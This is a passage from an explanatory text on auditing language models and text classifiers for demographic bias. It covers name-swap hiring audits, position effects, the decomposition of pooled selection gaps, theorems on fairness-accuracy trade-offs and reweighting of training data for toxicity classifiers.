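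Swaps are useful because the two candidates are identical except for the edited words, so auditors don't have to establish whether the men and women in the data were equally qualified. If the difference in outputs persists over many pairs, the edited words caused it. As with the pronoun swaps on Bias in Bios, however, the test measures only the effect of those words, not of proxies such as attendance at a women's college.

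The edited words may also carry more information than the auditor intended. A first name suggests a generation and a social class as well as a gender. Doris is probably older than Chloe, and many British readers would guess that Tarquin's parents were wealthier than Wayne's. Names also differ in how common they are, how many pieces a model splits them into and which famous people share them. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* cites evidence that language models respond to all three differences. Auditors can reduce these problems by using many names per group and matching names across groups for age and popularity.

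Matching the names may not be enough, because a model can infer age from gender. Stanford (2025) describes a study in *Nature* by Guilbeault and colleagues on stereotypes about older women. In part of the study, ChatGPT evaluated nearly 40,000 CVs. According to DIGIT, it treated the women as younger and less qualified than older male applicants, and it rated older men more highly for the same positions. Changing the gender on a CV may therefore also change the age the model infers. Giving both versions the same date of birth would show how much of the gap depends on assumed age, though real applicants who leave out their date of birth are still affected by the whole gap.

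### Grading call-centre staff

Some companies use language models to grade their staff's conversations with customers, and the grades can affect pay and promotion. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues audited 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer, gave their confidence in each answer and wrote coaching notes. The team edited the transcripts by replacing words, inserting text such as a mention that the agent uses a screen reader, or adding a header with details such as the agent's job title. Another language model checked that each edit had preserved the meaning.

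The flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. The audit covered 13 kinds of change, and only four concerned the agent's identity (gender, ethnicity, religion and disability), so these figures are not rates of gender or racial bias. The other changes included the agent's politeness, the customer's status and the time of the call. Information about the agent's past performance had the largest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. An employer can prevent this effect by not showing the model old scores. Cues in the conversation, such as a few words of Spanish or a "God bless", are harder to remove and were a persistent source of bias.

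Some of the flips may reflect the general instability that Yang and colleagues found with neutral paraphrases. The swaps also did not always isolate the intended attribute. One gender example replaces "Michael" with "Priya", which changes the agent's apparent ethnicity as well.

Larger models and more strongly aligned ones (those trained more heavily to follow human preferences) tended to be more consistent. Across the 18 models, however, the more accurate ones were not reliably fairer. A model that answered "yes" to every question, for instance, would be perfectly consistent but often wrong. A company that chooses the most accurate grader may therefore not be choosing the fairest.

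### From a name to an occupation

Most audits examine only a model's inputs and outputs. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* also examines how four small open models represent first names internally, to test whether those representations predict the models' biased decisions.

The method starts with nine pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he". For each word, the researchers averaged the model's embeddings over thousands of Wikipedia sentences. They subtracted the midpoint of each pair and found the direction $\vec{g}$ along which the results varied most. The dot product of a name's embedding $\vec{n}$ with this direction,

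$$\vec{n} \cdot \vec{g}$$

is a single number for how feminine or masculine the name is to the model. To check it, they trained logistic regressions to predict the gender associated with 470 names. Given the full embeddings, these were right for 66% to 77% of names, depending on the model. Given only the single number, they were right for 68% to 81%, so the number retains most of what the embedding contains about gender.

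The model's internal number for a name's gender depends on context. The same name was represented as more feminine in a sentence about a nurse and more masculine in one about a comedian. To test whether names also influence the occupations the model predicts, the researchers put different names into a fixed set of biographies from Bias in Bios, using over 12 million prompts. Names with more feminine representations often raised the probability of occupations in which most workers are women. But the correlation between a name's number and the model's errors was limited, and the researchers concluded that the number is not yet a reliable way to detect bias, so auditors still have to examine the model's decisions.

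### Why hiring audits disagree

Many recent audits concern hiring, and their results conflict on whom the models favour. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) altered real applications for teaching jobs in a large US school district and found that the models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports a test of leading models on about 361,000 fictitious CVs, in which the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. An audit of race that pooled men and women could have missed much of the disadvantage to Black men.

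In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several mid-sized open language models 332,044 real job postings and asked which of two equally qualified candidates, a man or a woman, should get an interview. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

The type of job is one possible explanation. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) generated over 14,000 CVs typical of the Mexican labour market in six types of occupation, and changed only the name and stated gender. CVs for truck driving jobs scored higher when presented as men's, while CVs for nursing and primary school teaching jobs scored higher when presented as women's. Researchers who audited only one of these occupations could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on which they chose.

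### An audit of 98 occupations

A larger study, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, found the same pattern in the United States. Elass (2024), *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, preregistered the plan, which was to have models write and then screen CVs after being told that the job seeker was a woman, that the job seeker was a man, or nothing about gender. The fullest account of the results is in a Russian news report, Antipov (2026), *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*. The researchers, from Bocconi University in Milan, used six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to produce 35,280 CVs in 98 occupations.

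The bias began when the models wrote the CVs. They described women more often as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate classifier they trained could tell whether a model had written a CV for a man or a woman 81% of the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues' best result on scrubbed biographies was 68%, though the texts and classifiers differ too much for a close comparison. As with Leininger and colleagues' German CVs, the models, not the applicants, introduced the differences in wording.

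When the models graded the CVs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same proportion where women hold more than 80%. Across all occupations, the average difference was close to zero.

A cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a larger difference in outcomes. The gap in scores was 2.7%, but in a simulated first round of selection, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to get through. Suppose men's scores are spread evenly between 60 and 100 and the cut-off is 80, so half of the men pass. If every woman scores 2 points lower than a man with the same CV, women's scores run from 58 to 98, and 45% of them pass. The 2-point difference, which is 2.5% of the men's average score, lowers women's chance of an interview by 5 percentage points.

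The team also separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the stated gender. Let $S(t, l)$ be the average score of CVs that a model wrote for gender $t$ and that carry the label $l$, with $w$ for women and $m$ for men. The total gap splits into two parts:

$$S(w,w) - S(m,m) = \underbrace{[S(w,w) - S(w,m)]}_{\text{stated gender}} + \underbrace{[S(w,m) - S(m,m)]}_{\text{wording}}$$

An ordinary swap audit measures only the effect of stated gender, because the wording stays the same. Antipov reports that stated gender and wording both affected the scores, so a woman could lose out when a model drafted her CV and again when a model graded it. Detailed information about education and experience made the CVs less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in grading, and asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect.

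The models also recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. When the researchers signalled gender with a first name instead of stating it, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 recommended more, so an auditor who tested only one kind of signal would have drawn the wrong conclusion about that model.

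In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that the opposing effects explain why earlier studies disagreed, and that auditors should examine each occupation separately. This is convincing for studies that covered different jobs, but the models must also differ. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave every model the same postings, and the share of callbacks that went to women still ranged from 1.4% to 87.3%. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the slight preference for women and non-white candidates comes from the later stages of training, in which developers try to correct bias, although they did not test this.

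The age of the models may also matter. In earlier results from the Bocconi project, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that language models discriminated against women, particularly in male-dominated occupations. The near-zero average came two years later, with newer models. All these results come from simulated hiring in English for the US labour market, and they do not measure how often real employers have turned down women because of a model's score.

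### Forced choices and the order of candidates

The way an auditor poses the question can affect the result as much as the job does. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi made their models choose between a man and a woman who were equally qualified. If a model gives one gender a slightly higher probability and always outputs its most likely answer, it will choose that gender every time. A model with a callback rate of 1.4% for women might therefore have given the two candidates almost identical scores.

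*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) tested 22 models on CVs with men's and women's names. When the models had to choose between a man and a woman, they tended to choose the woman. When they rated each CV separately, women's average scores were only negligibly higher. Most of the models also substantially preferred whichever candidate came first in the prompt.

The order in which candidates are listed can affect a model's choice far more than their gender. *Fragile preferences* tested three models released in 2024. In pairs of a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. When both candidates had the same gender, it chose the favoured position 93.6% of the time. For Llama 3 8B, that rate fell from 89.2% in same-gender pairs to 72.3% in mixed ones, so gender sometimes overrode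 position. An auditor who always listed the man first would have mistaken much of this position effect for gender bias. Presenting every pair in both orders prevents this mistake, but it can also make arbitrary choices look fair.

*Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* (2026) audited three models that assign nurses to tasks. For both technical tasks and tasks such as educating patients, the models always chose the nurse labelled "Candidate A", and in 99% of cases they had given the two nurses identical ratings. The models chose men equally often in both categories, but because they were following the label, this doesn't show an absence of stereotyping. Gender did affect choices in intimate care, where changing the patient's gender switched the choice from the female nurse to the male one 57 times and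 never the other way. Whether that counts as bias is debatable, since some patients prefer a nurse of their own gender.

### Amazon's CV tool and Perspective

The best-known failure of a hiring classifier became public through a Reuters report in October 2018, not a swap audit. Five people familiar with the project told Reuters that Amazon had started building a tool in 2014 to score CVs from one to five stars. The developers trained it on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool did not treat men and women equally when scoring candidates for software and other technical jobs. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

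Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms as neutral, but it could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways, and it disbanded the team by early 2017. Swapping first names might have missed the problem, because the words were proxies for gender. An auditor who already suspected "women's" could have deleted it and compared the scores, but "executed" would have been much harder to guess. The scale of the harm is also unclear, because the report gives no TPR gap or number of people affected, and Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

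Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched the comment-scoring service Perspective in 2017. Websites can use its toxicity scores to hold back comments for a moderator, sort them or warn people before they post, and the harm from a biased score depends on the use. With the later version that Borkan and colleagues tested, a website that blocked only comments above a well-chosen threshold would have mistakenly blocked few harmless sentences containing "homosexual". A website that put the least toxic comments at the top would still have placed those sentences below other harmless comments. The test used artificial sentences, so it doesn't measure how many real comments were affected.

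Jigsaw has announced that it will close Perspective at the end of 2026. Outsiders will then not be able to repeat the earlier audits, and researchers who used its scores to measure toxicity in their own work will find it hard to reproduce their results.

### What pooled records hide

Records of real decisions capture what a swap test leaves out, since they reflect every proxy in every application. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* discusses a 2026 study of 4 million job applications. The system that assessed them was not a plain text classifier, so the study is poor evidence of what classifiers learn from words. However, it showed disparities when each position was examined separately that were hidden when the applications were pooled, and pooling can hide disparities in an audit of any selection system.

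This can happen even if the system disadvantages the same group for every job. In an invented example, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants apply for two jobs at the same company.

| | White applicants | White applicants selected | Black applicants | Black applicants selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| Office job | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
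| Both | 1,000 | 360 (36%) | 1,000 | 360 (36%) |

In each job, Black applicants are selected at two thirds of the rate for white applicants. US regulators generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Yet when the jobs are pooled, both groups have the same selection rate, because most of the Black applicants applied for the job that was easier to get.

If $s_{g,j}$ is the share of group $g$'s applications that go to position $j$, and $r_{g,j}$ is the group's selection rate there, the pooled gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is

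$$\sum_j s_{b,j}\,(r_{a,j} - r_{b,j}) \;+\; \sum_j (s_{a,j} - s_{b,j})\,r_{a,j}$$

The left-hand sum contains the gaps within positions, and the right-hand sum reflects where people applied. With white applicants as group $a$, the sums here are 18 and −18 percentage points, so they cancel. The average in the Bocconi study was near zero for a different reason. The gaps favoured men in some occupations and women in others, so they would have cancelled even if men and women had applied for the same jobs in the same proportions.

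When an auditor analyzes each position separately, chance alone can produce large gaps, because many positions attract few applicants. If an auditor tests 1,000 positions at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear biased even if none of them is. The auditor has to correct for the number of tests or check whether the same positions show a gap in a later year.

Even a large and stable gap does not show that the system used race. The applicants may have differed in experience, or the system may have relied on a proxy for race. Most hiring records can't settle this because they lack the true label, which is how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Without it, an auditor can check demographic parity but not equal opportunity. Swap audits avoid the problem by giving both candidates the same qualifications, but they can't show how many people a system has harmed, or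 whether a gap found with invented CVs also occurs among real applicants.

An auditor with access to both the records and the system can combine the methods. The auditor can use the records to find the positions with the largest gaps, then swap names and other signals in the real applications for those positions, much as Gaebler and colleagues did with applications for teaching jobs. If the swaps change the scores, the system is responding to the signals. If the scores barely change, the gap must come from proxies that the auditor did not swap or from differences in the applicants' qualifications. The auditor would need evidence of job performance to tell which.

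## Theorems on when fairness costs accuracy

When an audit shows a gap between groups, the developer will want to know how much closing it would reduce accuracy. Theorems partly determine the answer, and they hold for every classifier, from word-count models to the largest language models. The reduction depends mainly on the fairness criterion and on whether the labels are correct.

### The floor under demographic parity

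Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that a classifier that satisfies demographic parity must make errors whenever the base rates differ. Let $p_g$ be the base rate of group $g$ and $\text{Err}_g$ the share of its texts that the classifier labels wrongly. Then

$$\text{Err}_a + \text{Err}_b \geq |p_a - p_b|$$

The proof is short. Let $q_g$ be the share of group $g$ that the classifier marks as positive. False positives push $q_g$ above $p_g$ and missed cases push it below, so the distance between the two cannot exceed the share of texts with either kind of error:

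$$|q_g - p_g| \leq \text{Err}_g$$

Going from $p_a$ to $p_b$ directly is never longer than going by way of $q_a$ and $q_b$, so

$$|p_a - p_b| \leq |p_a - q_a| + |q_a - q_b| + |q_b - p_b| \leq \text{Err}_a + |q_a - q_b| + \text{Err}_b$$

Under demographic parity $q_a = q_b$, the middle term disappears, and the bound follows.

In the recruiter's example, 60% of the men and 20% of the women were engineers, so the two error rates must add up to at least 40 points. With 100 biographies in each group, accuracy cannot exceed 80%. Even a recruiter who knew every true label could do no better. Marking 40 people in each group means missing 20 male engineers and wrongly marking 20 women. Marking 20 in each group means missing 40 male engineers, and marking 60 means wrongly marking 40 women. The total stays at 40 errors, and the recruiter only chooses who bears them. (The ceiling of 76% given earlier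 was lower because the recruiter left the men's predictions, with their 10 errors, unchanged.)

The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size, so Zhao and Gordon point out that overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in the smaller group. If only 10% of the biographies were women's, a classifier could satisfy demographic parity with an overall accuracy of 96% while misclassifying 40% of the women. The bound is also low for rare categories. If 3% of men and 1% of women are surgeons, the two groups' error rates need only add up to 2 percentage points. Errors that small can still matter, because with groups of equal size, a classifier that never predicts "surgeon" is 98% accurate.

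Partial parity reduces accuracy less than full parity does. If the recruiter accepts a 10-point gap between the shares of men and women marked, the middle term in the proof is 10 points and the accuracy ceiling rises to 85%. Under the four-fifths rule that US regulators apply to selection rates, the recruiter could mark 60 men and 48 women and reach 86%.

The bound also limits what erasure can achieve. If nothing in a representation distinguishes the groups, every classifier built on it satisfies demographic parity, so the bound applies even if the developer wasn't aiming for parity. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) show in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that when erasure is incomplete, the floor drops by the total variation distance between the groups' representations. This distance can be calculated from leakage. If the best possible classifier recovers gender from the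 representation 60% of the time, on equal numbers of men and women, the distance is 0.2 and the recruiter's floor falls from 40 points to 20.

### Why equal opportunity has no such floor

A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds whatever the base rates are. Under equalized odds, both groups share one true positive rate $T$ and one false positive rate $F$. The share of group $g$ marked as positive is $p_g T + (1-p_g)F$, and subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

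$$q_a - q_b = (p_a - p_b)(T - F)$$

For a perfect classifier, $T - F = 1$, so the gap in positive predictions equals the gap in base rates and the floor is zero. The equation also shows that when base rates are unequal, a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if $T = F$. Such a classifier predicts "engineer" at the same rate for engineers and non-engineers, so it is useless for telling them apart.

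Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend this to classifiers that meet both criteria approximately. If $\varepsilon$ is the gap in positive predictions and $\rho$ is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, then in each group

$$|T_g - F_g| \leq \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_a - p_b|}$$

With base rates of 60% and 20%, a classifier that keeps both gaps at or below 10 points can have a true positive rate at most 50 points above its false positive rate. The recruiter's original classifier had a difference of 80 points between these rates for men.

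Real classifiers are imperfect, and for them equal opportunity may reduce accuracy. Let $s$ be the probability that a biography describes an engineer, given the information available to the classifier. Marking the biography as an engineer's is wrong with probability $1-s$, and leaving it unmarked is wrong with probability $s$. The most accurate rule therefore marks every biography with $s$ above 0.5, and each departure from the rule adds $|1-2s|$ expected errors. If 10 women's biographies each have $s = 0.4$, the most accurate classifier leaves them all unmarked and misses about 4 engineers. Marking all 10 finds those 4 but adds about 6 false positives, a net increase of about two errors.

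Closing a gap therefore lowers accuracy little at first, when the classifier changes its decisions on doubtful texts, and more as it changes them on clearer ones. In the recruiter's example, the first 3 additional female engineers did not lower accuracy, and the next 3 lowered it by a point.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use the same reasoning to estimate the lowest error that any classifier could reach at each level of fairness. The best rule for equal opportunity has a separate threshold for each group. If group $a$ has the higher true positive rate, the thresholds are

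$$t_a = \frac{1}{2 - \lambda/\pi_a}, \qquad t_b = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda/\pi_b}$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of all texts that are true positives from group $g$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction. Male engineers make up 30% of the recruiter's biographies and female engineers 10%. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the threshold for men rises to about 0.52 and the one for women falls to about 0.45. The women's threshold moves further because finding one more engineer raises the true positive rate more in a group that has few.

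Existing methods generally made more errors than this estimated minimum on synthetic data and a standard income dataset. Some of the accuracy loss reported for a fairness method may therefore come from the method itself and be avoidable. However, the estimate requires good values of $s$ for every text, which few text datasets provide.

Equalized odds lowers accuracy more than equal opportunity does, and the extra loss can benefit nobody. After the recruiter lowers the women's threshold until both groups have a true positive rate of 90%, the false positive rate is 15% for women and 10% for men. One way to equalise the false positive rates is to add two false positives among the men, which lowers accuracy from 88% to 87%. Matsui Smola and Smola found similar levelling down in two datasets on income and one on reoffending. Rules that exactly equalised true and false positive rates across groups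 were as informative as any threshold rule for the group that was harder to predict, and lost information only about the group that was easier to predict.

### When one group is harder to classify

The demographic parity floor is zero when the base rates are equal, but equal base rates do not make two groups equally easy to classify. One group may write shorter texts, or in a dialect that the model handles badly. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, considers this case and asks how the overall error $E$ depends on the ratio $k$ between the error rate outside group $b$ and the error rate within it. If $b$ makes up a share $w$ of the texts, and $E_b^*$ is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on them, then

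$$E = \text{Err}_b\,[w + (1-w)k] \;\geq\; E_b^*\,[w + (1-w)k]$$

The first theorem in *No-Free-Fairness* is a slightly weaker form of this inequality. When the error rates are equal, $k = 1$ and the overall error is at least $E_b^*$. Suppose the lowest possible error rate is 12% for women's biographies and 10% for men's. A developer who requires equal error rates has to accept 12% for both, which means classifying men's biographies less accurately than possible. Than concludes that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair", which goes too far, since a classifier that is wrong 12% of the time for both groups may still be good.

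The theorem also covers less than the paper suggests. It requires a cost that no classifier can avoid, but Than lists demographic parity and equalized odds among the criteria it can express. For demographic parity, the "cost" is a positive prediction, which a classifier can avoid by marking nobody. A classifier can also avoid missed cases by marking everyone. Both minimum costs are therefore zero, so the theorem is informative about total error but not about these criteria.

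A second theorem concerns classifiers that learn from limited data, even with perfectly clean labels. It states that in the worst case the ratio of error rates is at least 1/4 on average. But equality is a ratio of 1, which this does not rule out. The paper also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more training examples. That claim rests on a lower bound for the worst-case error,

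$$\frac{1-w}{4}\,c$$

where $c$ is a constant in the definition of the fairness measure. The bound holds for every $c$ up to 1, and the error itself does not depend on $c$, so one may simply set $c = 1$. What remains is the familiar result that no learning method can guarantee a low error on every conceivable problem. It holds with or without a fairness requirement.

The third theorem is more useful for text classifiers. It uses the lowest error that a given type of model can reach instead of the lowest error that any classifier can reach. A word-count model cannot represent how a neighbouring word changes the meaning of a slur, so its lowest possible error on one dialect may be high even if a transformer's is not. In that case, the developer can make error rates equal with less loss of accuracy by changing the model, and the loss measured with a word-count model may be a poor estimate of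 the loss with a transformer.

### Criteria that exclude each other

A different set of theorems concerns conflicts between fairness criteria. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from an equation that holds for any classifier in any group with base rate $p$:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

Here FPR is the false positive rate and PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With the recruiter's base rates, $p/(1-p)$ is 1.5 for men and 0.25 for women, so men would have six times the false positive rate of women. If PPV and TPR were both 90%, the false positive rates would be 15% for men and 2.5% for women.

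The equation explains a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. The developer replied that the high-risk label was correct equally often for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones had reoffended.

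Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They require calibration within each group, so that 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 are positive, and so on. They also require that true positives have the same average score $m_1$ in both groups, and true negatives the same average score $m_0$. All these conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola give a short proof. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so $p_g = p_g m_1 + (1-p_g)m_0$. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

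$$p_a - p_b = (p_a - p_b)(m_1 - m_0)$$

If the base rates differ, $m_1 - m_0$ must be 1, so every positive case scores 1 and every negative case scores 0.

Both theorems show a drawback of equalized odds, though neither sets a limit on accuracy. If an imperfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, its positive predictions will usually be correct less often for the group with the lower base rate. The recruiter would find that a smaller share of the women on the list than of the men were engineers, and might start to distrust the list when it includes women.

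### When the labels or the sample are biased

All these results assume that the labels are correct and the data representative. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) showed that when either assumption fails, a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate.

In an invented example, a company trains a classifier on the CVs of 100 men and 100 women. Half the CVs in each group are strong and half are weak. In both groups, 80% of the people with strong CVs and 20% of those with weak CVs are actually suitable for the job. But past recruiters labelled half of the suitable women as unsuitable. Only 20 of the 50 women with strong CVs are therefore labelled suitable, so the classifier that fits the labels best accepts the men with strong CVs and no women.

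| | No constraint: accepts men with strong CVs | Equal opportunity: accepts everyone with a strong CV |
|---|---|---|
| TPR for men, by the recorded labels | 80% | 80% |
| TPR for women, by the recorded labels | 0% | 80% |
| Accuracy by the recorded labels | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| True accuracy | 65% | 80% |

Equal opportunity lowers accuracy by 5 points when measured against the recorded labels, but raises it by 15 points when measured against the true labels. The recruiters overlooked suitable women at random, so the suitable women they did label positive are a representative sample of all suitable women. The true positive rate for this sample is therefore still a reliable estimate of the rate for all suitable women.

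Blum and Stangl proved that requiring equal opportunity can recover the best classifier from training data with a range of biases. They assume that the groups have equal true base rates, that the best classifier is equally accurate for both, and that the bias affects only the disadvantaged group. If that group makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, the method works however severe the bias is, provided that some of the group's positive examples survive. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so a real training set might give a worse result.

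Equalized odds would have ruled out the better classifier in the example. Measured against the recorded labels, its false positive rate is 20% for men and 40% for women, because the suitable women whom the recruiters rejected count as false positives. Demographic parity would have allowed this classifier, but it fails when suitable women are missing from the data instead of mislabelled. If 50 of 100 women are suitable and 25 of those never enter the dataset, a perfect classifier marks a third of the remaining women and half of the men as suitable, so forcing the two shares to be equal would introduce errors.

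*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) proved a more general version of this last result. Even a model that is correct about an unbiased world can show a demographic parity gap on a biased sample, so a developer who removes the gap may move away from the fair model.

They also offer a way to test whether label bias alone could explain a difference in base rates. In one of their made-up datasets, 71% of the men and 27% of the women have a positive label. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label and no man with only a bachelor's degree has one. Random mislabelling of men would have produced some exceptions, so the men's labels must be correct. Among women, those with doctorates have the highest share of positive labels, at two thirds. At most a third of the qualified women can therefore have lost their positive label, which puts the women's true base rate at 41% or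 less, so mislabelling cannot explain the whole gap. The test assumes that the bias depends only on a person's group and true label, and would be invalid if, for example, a recruiter was harsher on women with weaker degrees.

### When the correlation does not last

Making a classifier fairer can also make it more accurate if it will be used on data that differ from its training data. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that identifies waterbirds partly by the water behind them and does badly when the birds are on land.

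The same can happen with pronouns. Suppose a classifier has to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses'. Of every 100 biographies, 80 describe the work so clearly that the classifier always gets them right. In the other 20, the description points to the right job 70% of the time. In the training data, the pronoun points to the right job 90% of the time, so the classifier follows the pronoun when the two disagree. It gets 18 of the 20 right, for an accuracy of 98%. Without pronouns, it would get 14 right, for an accuracy of 94%.

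A hospital group then uses the classifier in a country where half the surgeons and half the nurses are women. The pronoun now indicates the right occupation only half the time, and accuracy falls to 90%. The version without pronouns still reaches 94%, so removing the pronoun raises accuracy by 4 points here, after lowering it by 4 on the old data. In general, removing the pronoun improves accuracy when, in the unclear biographies, it predicts occupation less accurately than the description it overrides. In this example, that means the pronoun is right less than 70% of the time.

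Developers can test for this before releasing a classifier by reversing the spurious correlation in the test data and measuring how far accuracy and fairness fall, as *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) describes. The test measures how much a model depends on the correlation, but not whether the correlation will change in practice. The share of women among surgeons changes slowly, so an occupation classifier used on similar biographies next year would probably lose accuracy if pronouns were removed. There is a stronger case for removing identity terms. If "gay" appears mostly in abusive comments in the training data, a classifier that relies on the word will do badly on a forum where gay people talk about their lives.

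### Whether "trade-off" is the right description

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to how researchers frame the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Researchers usually measure accuracy as agreement with recorded labels, which may reflect past discrimination. Their example is US lenders, who denied loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely to default. A model that correctly classifies these applicants as qualified is scored as less accurate. If accuracy has past unfairness built into it, they argue, a trade-off curve plots fairness against unfairness. They add that researchers talk about the "cost of fairness" but hardly ever the "cost of accuracy", as though only fairness needed justifying.

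They also criticise the common proposal to soften the trade-off by collecting more data on disadvantaged groups, because these groups are often under more surveillance already and the proposal would add to it. Instead, they want researchers to state their assumptions about past discrimination and check how the conclusions change under different ones. Blum and Stangl had already done something close to this for biased labels.

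Some differences in base rates are real. Kleinberg and colleagues mention medical conditions whose frequency varies widely between groups, and say that equal average scores for whole groups are often neither feasible nor desirable. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women than in men, so a classifier that flagged equal shares of men's and women's medical notes for it would be wrong very often, and correcting the labels would not help.

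The critique is therefore strongest when the label is someone's judgement, such as a callback or a toxicity rating, and weakest when it is a fact that annotators could hardly get wrong. The occupations in Bias in Bios are mostly facts, so the lower bound on error under demographic parity applies to them. But a real difference between groups can still be unjust. If discrimination kept women out of surgery, the label "surgeon" is correct, but the base rate still results from that discrimination. The bound then gives the minimum loss of accuracy under demographic parity, and the developer has to decide on other grounds whether to accept it.

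Many moderation datasets fall between these cases. Comments in one dialect are labeled "offensive" more often than comments in another, partly because annotators misread the dialect and perhaps partly because of a real difference. To find out how much this matters, a developer can ask people who know the dialect to relabel a random sample of the test comments, then measure the classifier's accuracy on the new labels with and without the fairness constraint.

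## Experiments that change the training data

Retraining a classifier on changed data may remove a spurious correlation it learned from the original data. The developer can add texts, copy texts with some words changed, give some texts more weight, delete words or correct labels. These changes don't alter the training method, so developers can use them with almost any type of classifier.

### Adding harmless comments

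Early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the 127,820 training comments, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. If the training set had the same proportion of toxic comments as their test set, about 10%, then roughly 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic.

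For each over-represented identity term, the team added enough harmless texts to bring the toxic share down to the average for the whole dataset. If $N_w$ comments contain the word $w$, $T_w$ of them are toxic and the overall toxic share is $r$, the number of texts to add is

$$\frac{T_w}{r} - N_w$$

By the rounded figures above, "gay" appeared in about 640 comments, of which about 370 were toxic, so it needed about 3,200 more harmless texts. The team added 4,620 texts for all the words, so most were probably for "gay". They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be shorter and their network was sensitive to length. The new texts came from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed to be harmless. They checked 1,000 of the texts and found that 99.5% were harmless.

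To find out whether extra data of any kind would have helped, they also trained a control network with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles. They tested all the networks on ordinary comments and on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" (harmless) and "I hate all [identity]" (toxic). The equality difference measures how much an error rate varies between identity terms. For false positives it is

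$$\sum_{t} \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\right|$$

where $\text{FPR}_t$ is the false positive rate on sentences containing the term $t$.

| | Original data | Random texts added | Chosen texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

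The chosen texts reduced the false positive difference by 29% and the false negative difference by 16%, with almost no loss in AUC. The random texts made all four measures slightly worse, so the improvement came from the choice of texts.

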